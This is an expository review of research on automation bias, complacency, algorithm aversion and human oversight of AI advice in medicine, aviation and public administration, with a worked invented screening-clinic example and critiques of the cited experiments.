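# Automation bias, after-the-fact rationalisation and diffused responsibility in decisions made with AI advice

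## What a human in the loop does, and what makes a decision under uncertainty a good one

Many decisions that people once made alone now begin with a computer's recommendation. Software marks suspicious areas on a scan, a flight computer proposes a route, and a scoring system sorts unemployed people into groups. Organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the machine's errors and to answer for the result. Researchers have found several problems with this safeguard. People sometimes follow a machine even when the available evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. When someone asks them afterwards why they decided as they did, their explanation may not match their actual reasons. They may also feel less responsible for a result when a machine contributed to it. Many experiments have studied wrong advice, going back to cockpit studies in the 1990s, but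 few studies examine the reasons people give after taking advice from an AI system.

Whether a person has failed as a safeguard depends on what their job was and what a good decision would have looked like at the time, both of which are less obvious than they sound.

### What happens if the person does nothing

The operator is the person who decides with a machine's advice, such as a pilot, physician, caseworker or officer. A decision process has a human in the loop if a person must accept, reject or amend the machine's output before it takes effect. People also use the phrase in many other ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to separate traditions in aviation (where a person must prevent harm), autonomous weapons (where a person must authorise the action) and machine learning (where people's responses become training data).

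Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role by whether a decision would still be made without that person's contribution. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the machine's decision would go ahead, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch", usually described as "on the loop". An older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this small step changes the kind of role the human has. They seem to be right, because a clerk who falls asleep causes a backlog at level 5 but lets every one of the machine's decisions through at level 6.

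Baum and Laux also count pure monitoring as being on the loop. In practice it differs a lot from a veto, because a veto window at least tells the operator that there is something to look at. A monitor has to notice unprompted. Some ordinary examples:

| | Medicine | Aviation | Public administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises and the person decides | Software marks an area on a mammogram; the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back | The flight computer proposes a changed route; the aircraft follows it only after a pilot confirms | A program suggests a support category for a jobseeker; the caseworker accepts or refuses it |
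| The machine decides unless the person objects | A laboratory system releases routine blood results after a set delay unless a doctor holds them | After a loss of cabin pressure, some autopilots begin an emergency descent when a countdown ends unless a pilot cancels it | A benefits system sends a repayment demand on a set date unless an official stops it |
| The person only monitors | A ventilator adjusts a patient's breathing support while a nurse watches the readings | The autopilot holds height and course while the pilots watch the instruments | A system grants or refuses claims by itself, and an official checks a sample of them later |

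Each form of human oversight has a different weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow and becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Checking a sample afterwards takes few resources, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the harm may already have happened by then, and that decisions about people outside the sample may never be checked.

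One person can also hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before the driver can do anything.

People with the same formal role in the loop can contribute very different amounts to a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with different access to help. Clerks could accept or refuse the program's category, so they were in the loop. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the program (departed from its recommendation) in just under 1 in 100 cases. The rules and software were the same everywhere, but in many areas the computer in effect made the decision,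 while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

### The decision, its cause, the reasons and the outcome

Suppose one of those clerks accepts the computer's category for a man who has been out of work for two years. Her decision is to accept it, given the options and information she had then. The cause is whatever led her to accept the category rather than reject it. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The reasons are what she says or writes about the decision, for instance that the category suits the man's work history, and the outcome is what happens to him.

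Any of these can be fine while the others are not. The category may suit the man's history, in which case her note justifies the decision, but the note is still a false account of why she made it if she was simply in a hurry. Similarly, a radiologist who orders a biopsy because the software flagged the scan, and then writes in the file about a faint shadow, may have described the image accurately but misstated her reason for ordering the biopsy.

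To find the cause of an operator's decision, one has to ask what the operator would have done if the machine had given different advice and all else had stayed the same. An experimenter can answer this for a group by showing different advice to comparable people. But nobody can rerun a single past case, so in practice people rely heavily on the operator's own account, which is why its accuracy matters.

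Having a human in the loop helps less than one might expect. By Baum and Laux's definition, the human's approval is a necessary cause of every decision, but their judgement may not affect what is decided. It has no effect, for example, if they click "approve" on everything.

Sometimes there is no clear answer to what a person would have thought without the machine. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for a long time, and whose own sense of which patients are in danger has come to reflect how the system assesses risk. The system influences her judgment even when she overrides it.

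The quality of the decision is a separate matter. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses decision theory's standard definition of the best decision. The operator has her own information *H* and the machine's signal *A*, but does not know the true state of the world *Y*. Each possible decision *d* has a loss *L(Y, d)* that depends on *Y*. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss given *H* and *A*. The definition includes neither the eventual outcome nor the operator's stated reasons.

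### An invented screening clinic

The numbers in this example are made up to show what meeting the definition requires. A clinic screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 10% of them have, so 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. An AI system flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, which is 90 patients from each group. A flagged patient therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease.

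A physician also reads each scan. She detects 80% of ill patients (her sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (her specificity). The machine flags one patient whose scan she reads as negative. Should she order a biopsy?

We first assume that she and the machine err independently. She then misses 20% of the 90 ill patients with a flag, which is 18, and clears 90% of the 90 healthy patients with a flag, which is 81. Her patient is one of these 99, so the chance that he is ill is 18 in 99, or about 18%. Her negative reading has lowered that chance from 50%, and he is probably healthy.

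She should order the biopsy anyway if a missed case is bad enough. Suppose a needless biopsy does one unit of harm and a missed case does nine. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected harm is 9 × *p* without a biopsy and 1 − *p* with one. The two are equal at *p* = 10%, and above that threshold ordering the biopsy does less expected harm. For the whole group of 99, ordering biopsies does 81 units of harm (the needless biopsies), and not ordering them does 162 (18 missed cases at nine units each). Physicians have long reasoned this way. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two such thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing further, and another between testing further and treating at once.

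So the physician does right to follow the machine against her own reading. The result is stronger than that, as the full set of cases shows:

| Machine | Physician | Ill | Healthy | Chance of disease | Act at a 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Positive | 72 | 9 | 89% | Yes |
| Flag | Negative | 18 | 81 | 18% | Yes |
| No flag | Positive | 8 | 81 | 9% | No |
| No flag | Negative | 2 | 729 | 0.3% | No |

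The best decision matches the machine's output in every row. A physician who always followed the machine would cost the clinic 180 units, and one who always followed her own reading would cost it 270. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen. The third row is just below the threshold, and if a missed case cost eleven times as much as a false alarm, her positive reading would justify a biopsy by itself. But the example still shows that deference is not in itself a bias. In this clinic a flawless decision-maker would never override the machine, and nobody could tell from the records alone whether a physician was deciding flawlessly or had stopped looking at the scans.

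Override rates from real use need the same caution. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. We can't tell from that figure whether the officers were biased or thinking for themselves without knowing how often the system was right and what other information they had. The Polish figure is more worrying because there is separate evidence that hurry and fear contributed to it.

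Of the 99 patients for whom the physician faces this choice, 81 are healthy, so about four in five of her biopsies prove unnecessary. A decision can be good even if it turns out badly most of the time. Anyone who reviews one of those 81 files will see that she read the scan correctly and then deferred to a computer that was wrong. Criticising her for this is outcome bias, the habit of rating a decision by its result.

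### When physician and machine make the same errors

Independence was a convenient assumption and often a false one. A physician and a machine that look at the same blurred image may well go wrong on the same patients. Keep their individual accuracy as before and let the errors overlap:

| Share of the machine's errors that the physician repeats | Chance of disease when both are positive | Chance of disease when the machine flags and she reads negative |
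|---|---|---|
| As many as chance would produce | 89% | 18% |
| Half | 63% | 25% |
| All | 47% | 100% |

The last column is correct, though it may look like a mistake. If she repeats every one of the machine's false alarms, she never clears a healthy patient it has flagged, so the only flagged patients she clears are ten ill ones whom she alone has missed. Total overlap is unrealistic, but even at half overlap in both kinds of error, her dissent is weaker evidence against the flag, and the case for the biopsy is stronger.

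Her agreement also loses value, which can change the right decision. Suppose a treatment is riskier, so that needless treatment does as much harm as a missed case and the threshold for treating is 50%. Two independent positive readings put the probability of disease at 89%, well above the threshold, but two positives from readers who make the same errors put it at 47%, which is too low to justify treatment. A physician who took her own reading as independent confirmation in the second case would feel nearly sure and be wrong more often than right.

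Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. People treat the machine's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence, so they count that evidence twice. In Amin and colleagues' model, the harm depends on how much of the machine's information the human already has. If the overlap is small, people gain from the advice even if they make this mistake. If it is moderate, a weak AI system makes their decisions worse than no advice would. If the overlap is large, letting either the human or the machine decide alone is always better. These results are theorems about an idealised decision-maker, but professionals make the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists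 wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own information, and they also erred by giving them too little weight.

### What automation leaves for the person to do

So far the physician has been alert and has read every scan. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why one should not count on that. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails.

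People are poor at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers may require a written log to keep the operator attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

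Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training one.

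Bainbridge's paper is an essay on other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. The half-hour limit concerns long watches over a quiet display, so it does not carry over directly to a physician who opens one scan after another. In another of her ironies, which does carry over, an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the organisation had thought inadequate. The physician in the invented clinic is in that position. She misses twice as many ill patients as the machine she checks, and when they disagree she has only her own reading to judge which of them is wrong.

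## Automation bias and how it differs from reasonable reliance

An operator shows automation bias when they rely on a machine's cues, or on the absence of an alert, without properly checking available evidence that contradicts them. This leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice despite such evidence. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire, even though the engine's own gauges read normal. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an aircraft drifts from its planned height, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter and the flight plan disagree.

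Complacency is a related failure of monitoring. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, follow earlier researchers in describing it as poorer detection of a system's malfunctions when it runs automatically than when people control it by hand. A complacent operator may go for months without a mistake because the machine makes none, whereas automation bias requires a case in which the machine and the evidence disagree. The two notions overlap because omission errors fit both descriptions.

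Relying on a machine without checking it can also be sensible. A check is worth making only if *q* × *L* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the check will reveal an error, *L* is the harm that catching the error prevents, and *c* is the value of the time and attention the check takes. A clerk who repeats every spreadsheet sum on a calculator is wasting time. Reliance is appropriate when following the advice is the better choice on the evidence available, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

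### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who did much of the early work, explained automation bias as a mental shortcut. People save effort where they can, and reading a computer's message is easier than checking the instruments. In a 1998 study of pilots, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite as an example of this view, Mosier, Skitka and others described the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If this explanation is right, most people who make these errors have not looked at the contrary evidence, and showing it to them should prevent most of the errors, whatever they think of the machine.

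Other researchers blame excessive trust. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might err raised their trust in it, even though the experimenters had told them it made twice as many errors as the participants did. If excessive trust is the cause, the people who overrate a machine the most should make the most errors, and some of them should follow it even after seeing that their instruments disagree with it.

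The two explanations are compatible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article based partly on an interview with Skitka, lists both people's liking for shortcuts and their tendency to treat computers as authorities among the causes.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the ideas of complacency and automation bias. They regarded both as responses to too much trust, linked by attention. An operator who trusts the machine pays less attention to the raw information and so misses whatever contradicts the machine. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three routes to a commission error: people may check too little, check but discount what they find, or look at the contradicting value without taking it in, which is also a failure of attention.

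The attention account therefore predicts some errors among people who did look, and more errors when other tasks compete for attention. But competing tasks can't be the whole cause. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on scans.

### Skitka's simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding.

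The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. In every case, the students could have found the right answer by glancing at another part of the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
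| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | (received none) |
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing an unannounced event, so the percentages of missed events are, if anything, too low.

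The aided group still did better overall. Each aided student gave about 11 more correct responses than an unaided student on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If students had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on 20 events in 100, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

Accounts of the experiment tend to leave out that people with the aid had a higher total score. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that people without the aid out-performed those with it. In the NASA report, people without the aid did better on the events it missed, but not in total score. Aviation Today reported both error rates and called them alarming for cockpit design, but did not mention the higher total.

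The experiment also fits poorly with the excessive-trust explanation, because the students as a group followed the aid even though they underrated it. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct. The students' average estimates of these figures were about 81% and 82%.

Differences between the students complicate this. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who believed the aid made them more accurate followed more (0.59). The correlations in Skitka's table, if she labelled them correctly, mean that students who doubted the aid made fewer errors, as the trust account predicts, although she writes the opposite in her summary. However, the students gave their estimates after the flights. Those who had checked the gauges would have caught the aid's mistakes and rated it lower, so their checking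 may have caused their doubt rather than resulted from it.

Trust in the aid can't explain these commission errors by itself. Every student with the aid correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. A student who has just read a perfect gauge has no reason to follow a contradicting message from an aid she thinks is right 81% of the time, or even 99%. Trust can at most explain why she didn't look at the gauge. There is also little sign that the students skipped the gauges to do something more useful. Their joystick tracking was not significantly better than the unaided group's, and they rated the session as equally difficult.

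### When the contrary evidence is in plain view

The simulated flights could not show whether people failed to look at the gauges or looked and discounted them. Skitka therefore ran three studies in which students read a short story that told them a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, so nobody could miss what the gauges showed. The students chose repeatedly which source to follow as the stated reliability of each and the risk changed. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so a group with no overall preference would average zero.

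In the aeroplane story, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, the gauges showed engine 2 failing, and the students had to shut one down. Their average score was 0.01. Most chose the more reliable source, and they had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The averages were also close to zero for 69 students who read about a car (−0.01) and 61 who read about a nuclear plant (0.04). Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauge readings, and make commission errors because they fail to look at the gauges.

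This conclusion is a little too strong. An average of zero can hide opposite preferences, and in the aeroplane story the scores had one peak on each side of zero, so some students favoured the computer and others the gauges. The choices were also hypothetical, and the story gave students information that an operator would have to look for. Reading that the gauges are 90% reliable and the computer 80% is easier than glancing at a needle while doing something else. The studies are good evidence that people can weigh the two sources sensibly, but they don't rule out that some operators look at a gauge without taking in the reading.

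Skitka also used the car and nuclear stories to test whether people simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the simulated flights, the aid's instructions always called for an action, while the gauges often implied that none was needed, so in the stories Skitka varied which source called for action. In the car story, one source warned that the engine had lost oil pressure and the driver should stop at once, while the other showed nothing wrong. Students tended to side with whichever source indicated that they should stop, provided the story put them in a safe neighbourhood. In the nuclear story, they tended to side with whichever source called for an emergency shutdown, and more so if a mistake could release radioactivity.

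Skitka calls this an action bias, but some of it seems reasonable. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong, and the two err independently. If the probability of overheating was 50% beforehand, it is now (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. Few people would keep a reactor running at that risk to avoid cutting off some residents' electricity for a few hours. As with the biopsies in the invented clinic, a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably false.

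Experiments that recorded what people checked provide better evidence on who verifies an aid's advice. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier ones, in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system while an aid diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in the other accepted it. Most of them had not verified it properly, and the tendency was stronger in people who had never experienced the aid failing, for example in training. Only a minority of those who had checked everything they needed to still made the error. Failure to check properly therefore seems to explain most, but not all, commission errors in these laboratory tasks.

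### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, distinguish weak from strong automation bias by what the operator knew. In weak bias, the operator follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, while in strong bias the operator knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as deference to the machine's judgement simply because it comes from the machine. They think strong bias interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

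Skitka's scenario studies suggest that strong bias should be uncommon. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on more recent work to show that it exists. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with a contradicting one from the AI. The change made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, which is about 7% of assisted estimates.

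Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a pathologist's lack of confidence in her own estimate may cause her to defer to the AI but does not settle whether she should. She may be right to defer, but that depends on whether her reliance matches how well the system performs. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that a small-business owner with an irregular income will repay. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well.

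The loan officer does seem biased, because he had a specific reason to doubt the machine about this applicant before anyone knew the outcome. But if we count the pathologists' 38 worse estimates as bias and their 29 better ones as successful reliance, we are judging each decision by its result. A pathologist doesn't know when she changes her estimate whether the change will improve it. A split of 38 to 29 could also easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that these experts deferred too much.

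An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) comes closer to what Jovchevski and colleagues need. Participants played a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with another player. They first judged from that player's past choices whether he would cooperate, and some then received advice. Among those who thought he very likely would not cooperate, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert. The AI label therefore led some participants to act against a judgement they had already formed, but we can't tell how many of them were making a mistake without knowing how often such advice is right.

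### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they discount or reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues as an example of research in which people avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it demonstrably outperforms them. Parasuraman and Riley called such behaviour "disuse" in 1997.

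The same person can show both aversion and automation bias, because people who think poorly of a machine may still fail to check it closely. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight on the whole, but any one of them could still miss a tumour because the software failed to mark it. Skitka's students rated their aid as less reliable than it was and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

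An override rate can't show whether an operator has automation bias or an aversion to the machine's advice, because someone who overrides one recommendation in ten may be rejecting the best advice and accepting the mistakes.

### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a pilot follows a wrong navigation instruction that nothing in the cockpit contradicts. Jovchevski and colleagues say this is not automation bias, because there was no contrary evidence to neglect. That seems right even if the pilot never looked at her instruments, since looking would have changed nothing. A habit of not checking them is better called complacency, and it is still dangerous because it could lead to an omission or commission error on another flight.

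Evidence may also be present but inaccessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise that the role requires could, with their best effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. Evidence is not accessible if the system's design or the workload makes it unreasonably hard to reach. A gauge on the same screen is clearly accessible, but a warning on page 40 of a file that the operator has one minute to read is not.

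They apply this to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used in the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets from large amounts of data. Some observers have called its use a case of automation bias, because analysts reportedly approved many targets with little scrutiny, sometimes in a few seconds each. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias did not cause the killings that resulted from the system's errors, to the extent that analysts lacked the time to verify a target or act on what they found. They call these cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

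This argument shifts the fault from the analyst to whoever set the pace, often rightly. But it assumes that the analyst had no time to check, and reports of quick approvals do not establish that. An analyst who approved a target in a few seconds, but could have taken ten minutes and chose not to, would fit the definition of weak bias. The argument also implies that an organisation could eliminate automation bias, in this sense, by cutting the time for each case until nobody could check anything, even though its decisions would be worse than before.

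Following advice can be the best decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The physician in the invented clinic who orders a biopsy despite her own negative reading knows of contrary evidence and sets it aside. A literal reading of strong automation bias would include this, but ordering the biopsy is the better decision even if the patient proves healthy. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify. Strong bias excludes her case only if it means giving contrary evidence less weight than it deserves.

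Finally, people may follow a machine they do not trust. In a survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable predictors of behaviour, but preferred to use them because this lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute such deference to institutional incentives and do not count it as automation bias. The Polish clerks who feared repercussions from their supervisors may be another example, and teaching them to check the computer's category more carefully would have done little to reduce that fear.

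## How often professionals follow wrong AI advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

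| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment can't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, because every reader had a suggestion for every image. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, since an unsure reader could simply take the suggested grade. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore probably combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. If an inexperienced reader would have graded 60% of the images correctly by herself, wrong advice lowered her accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct advice raised it by 20. A wrong grade is also not always a missed cancer, because a grade one step off on the scale counts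 as an error too.

### Physicians and pathologists

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

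Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points, twice the unadjusted overall gap of 11.6 points.

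The control group received error-free advice, so the trial does not compare AI with no AI. If these physicians would have scored 70% unaided, even the flawed set of advice helped them on balance. If they would have scored 84%, the flawed set did a lot of harm and the error-free set did almost no good. The trial also doesn't show whether the 20-hour training course helped, because every physician had taken it. It does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians with that training, even when they are free not to read it.

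The experiment with pathology experts described earlier produced a much lower figure, 7%, but it measures something different. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. The researchers recorded automation bias when an expert had been right alone, the AI was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was also wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, which gives the 7%.

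The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and those the expert had already got wrong, and this error could not occur in either case. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, for instance, it would have given wrong advice on 140 estimates, and 38 is 27% of those. Rosbach and colleagues point out that their 7% is in line with earlier medical studies, which found between 6% and 11%. None of these percentages can be compared with the mammography figures, which cover only the images with wrong advice.

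The AI's advice may not have caused all 38 changes. In the first round the experts' estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average, so an expert who looked at the same image again two weeks later could easily give an estimate on the other side of 25% without any advice. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI advice, so it did not measure how often this happens. The same doubt applies to the 29 estimates that changed from wrong to right.

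Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's figure pulled the experts' estimates towards it. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

*F* = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *A*

Here *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's, and *w* is the weight on the AI's estimate. A version of this formula fitted to the data gave the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. That is less than halfway to the AI's estimate, but it crosses the threshold, so the laboratory may run a test on an unsuitable sample.

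Part of that 0.44 could appear even if nobody read the AI's estimate. The AI and an expert taking a fresh look both rely on the same image, so the expert's second estimate will tend to resemble the AI's. However, the experts also moved towards the AI when this made their estimates worse, which is harder to explain by the shared image.

A weight of 0.44 is higher than people usually give to advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although 50% would generally be rational for good, independent advice. Overall, the AI helped these experts, reducing their average error without time pressure from 13.6 points to 11.7.

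### People who have no way to check

A pathologist can look at the cells again, but people who ask a chatbot a factual question often have only their own memory to check its answer against. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used was almost always wrong.

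In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. Some requests to the model had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. The figures were then 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

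Participants with AI were also more confident than those without it, despite being less accurate. In the second study design, which asked for confidence ratings, people without AI and with no money at stake answered 28% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 29.6. With AI, and again no money at stake, people answered 10% correctly and had an average confidence of 75.9.

Whether this was sensible delegation to a reliable tool depends on what people could have known at the time, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong. Three newer models the researchers tried all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect an answer about a film to be better than their own guess. In many cases people had only a faint memory to contradict the advice, so these errors also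 fall outside automation bias, which requires evidence that a person could have checked.

The near-disappearance of "I don't know" is still worrying, because a physician or caseworker who admits being unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. If a fluent AI answer removes that doubt, they may not look for the missing evidence.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an adviser that keeps misleading them. Participants first worked alone on 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion tested how much this record affected people's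 reliance on the model.

| | Model with a record of being always right | Model with a record of being always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion | Persuaded them 67% of the time | Persuaded them 21% of the time |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | Persuaded them 38% of the time | Persuaded them 48% of the time |

People who got feedback relied heavily on the model at first, but quickly relied on it less when they saw it make mistakes. Jones and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the two models were about equally persuasive when people got no feedback.

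These questions were hard to answer unaided. In a preliminary test, 90 students answered 47% of them correctly, no better than guessing between two options. Participants who received no feedback could rely only on the quality of the arguments, and a language model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Many operators also get little feedback. A clerk who accepts a program's category for a jobseeker may never find out whether another category would have helped more.

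In a further experiment with feedback, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The models and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the models may have persuaded people more often because their arguments were better, rather than because people trust machines more.

### Operators who resist the machine

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction that conflicted with warning signs from another source. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants.

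This is good evidence that people don't defer to algorithms more than to experts, at least in hypothetical decisions of this kind. But they may still rely too much on advice in general, since someone who follows every prediction too readily would treat the algorithm and the expert alike.

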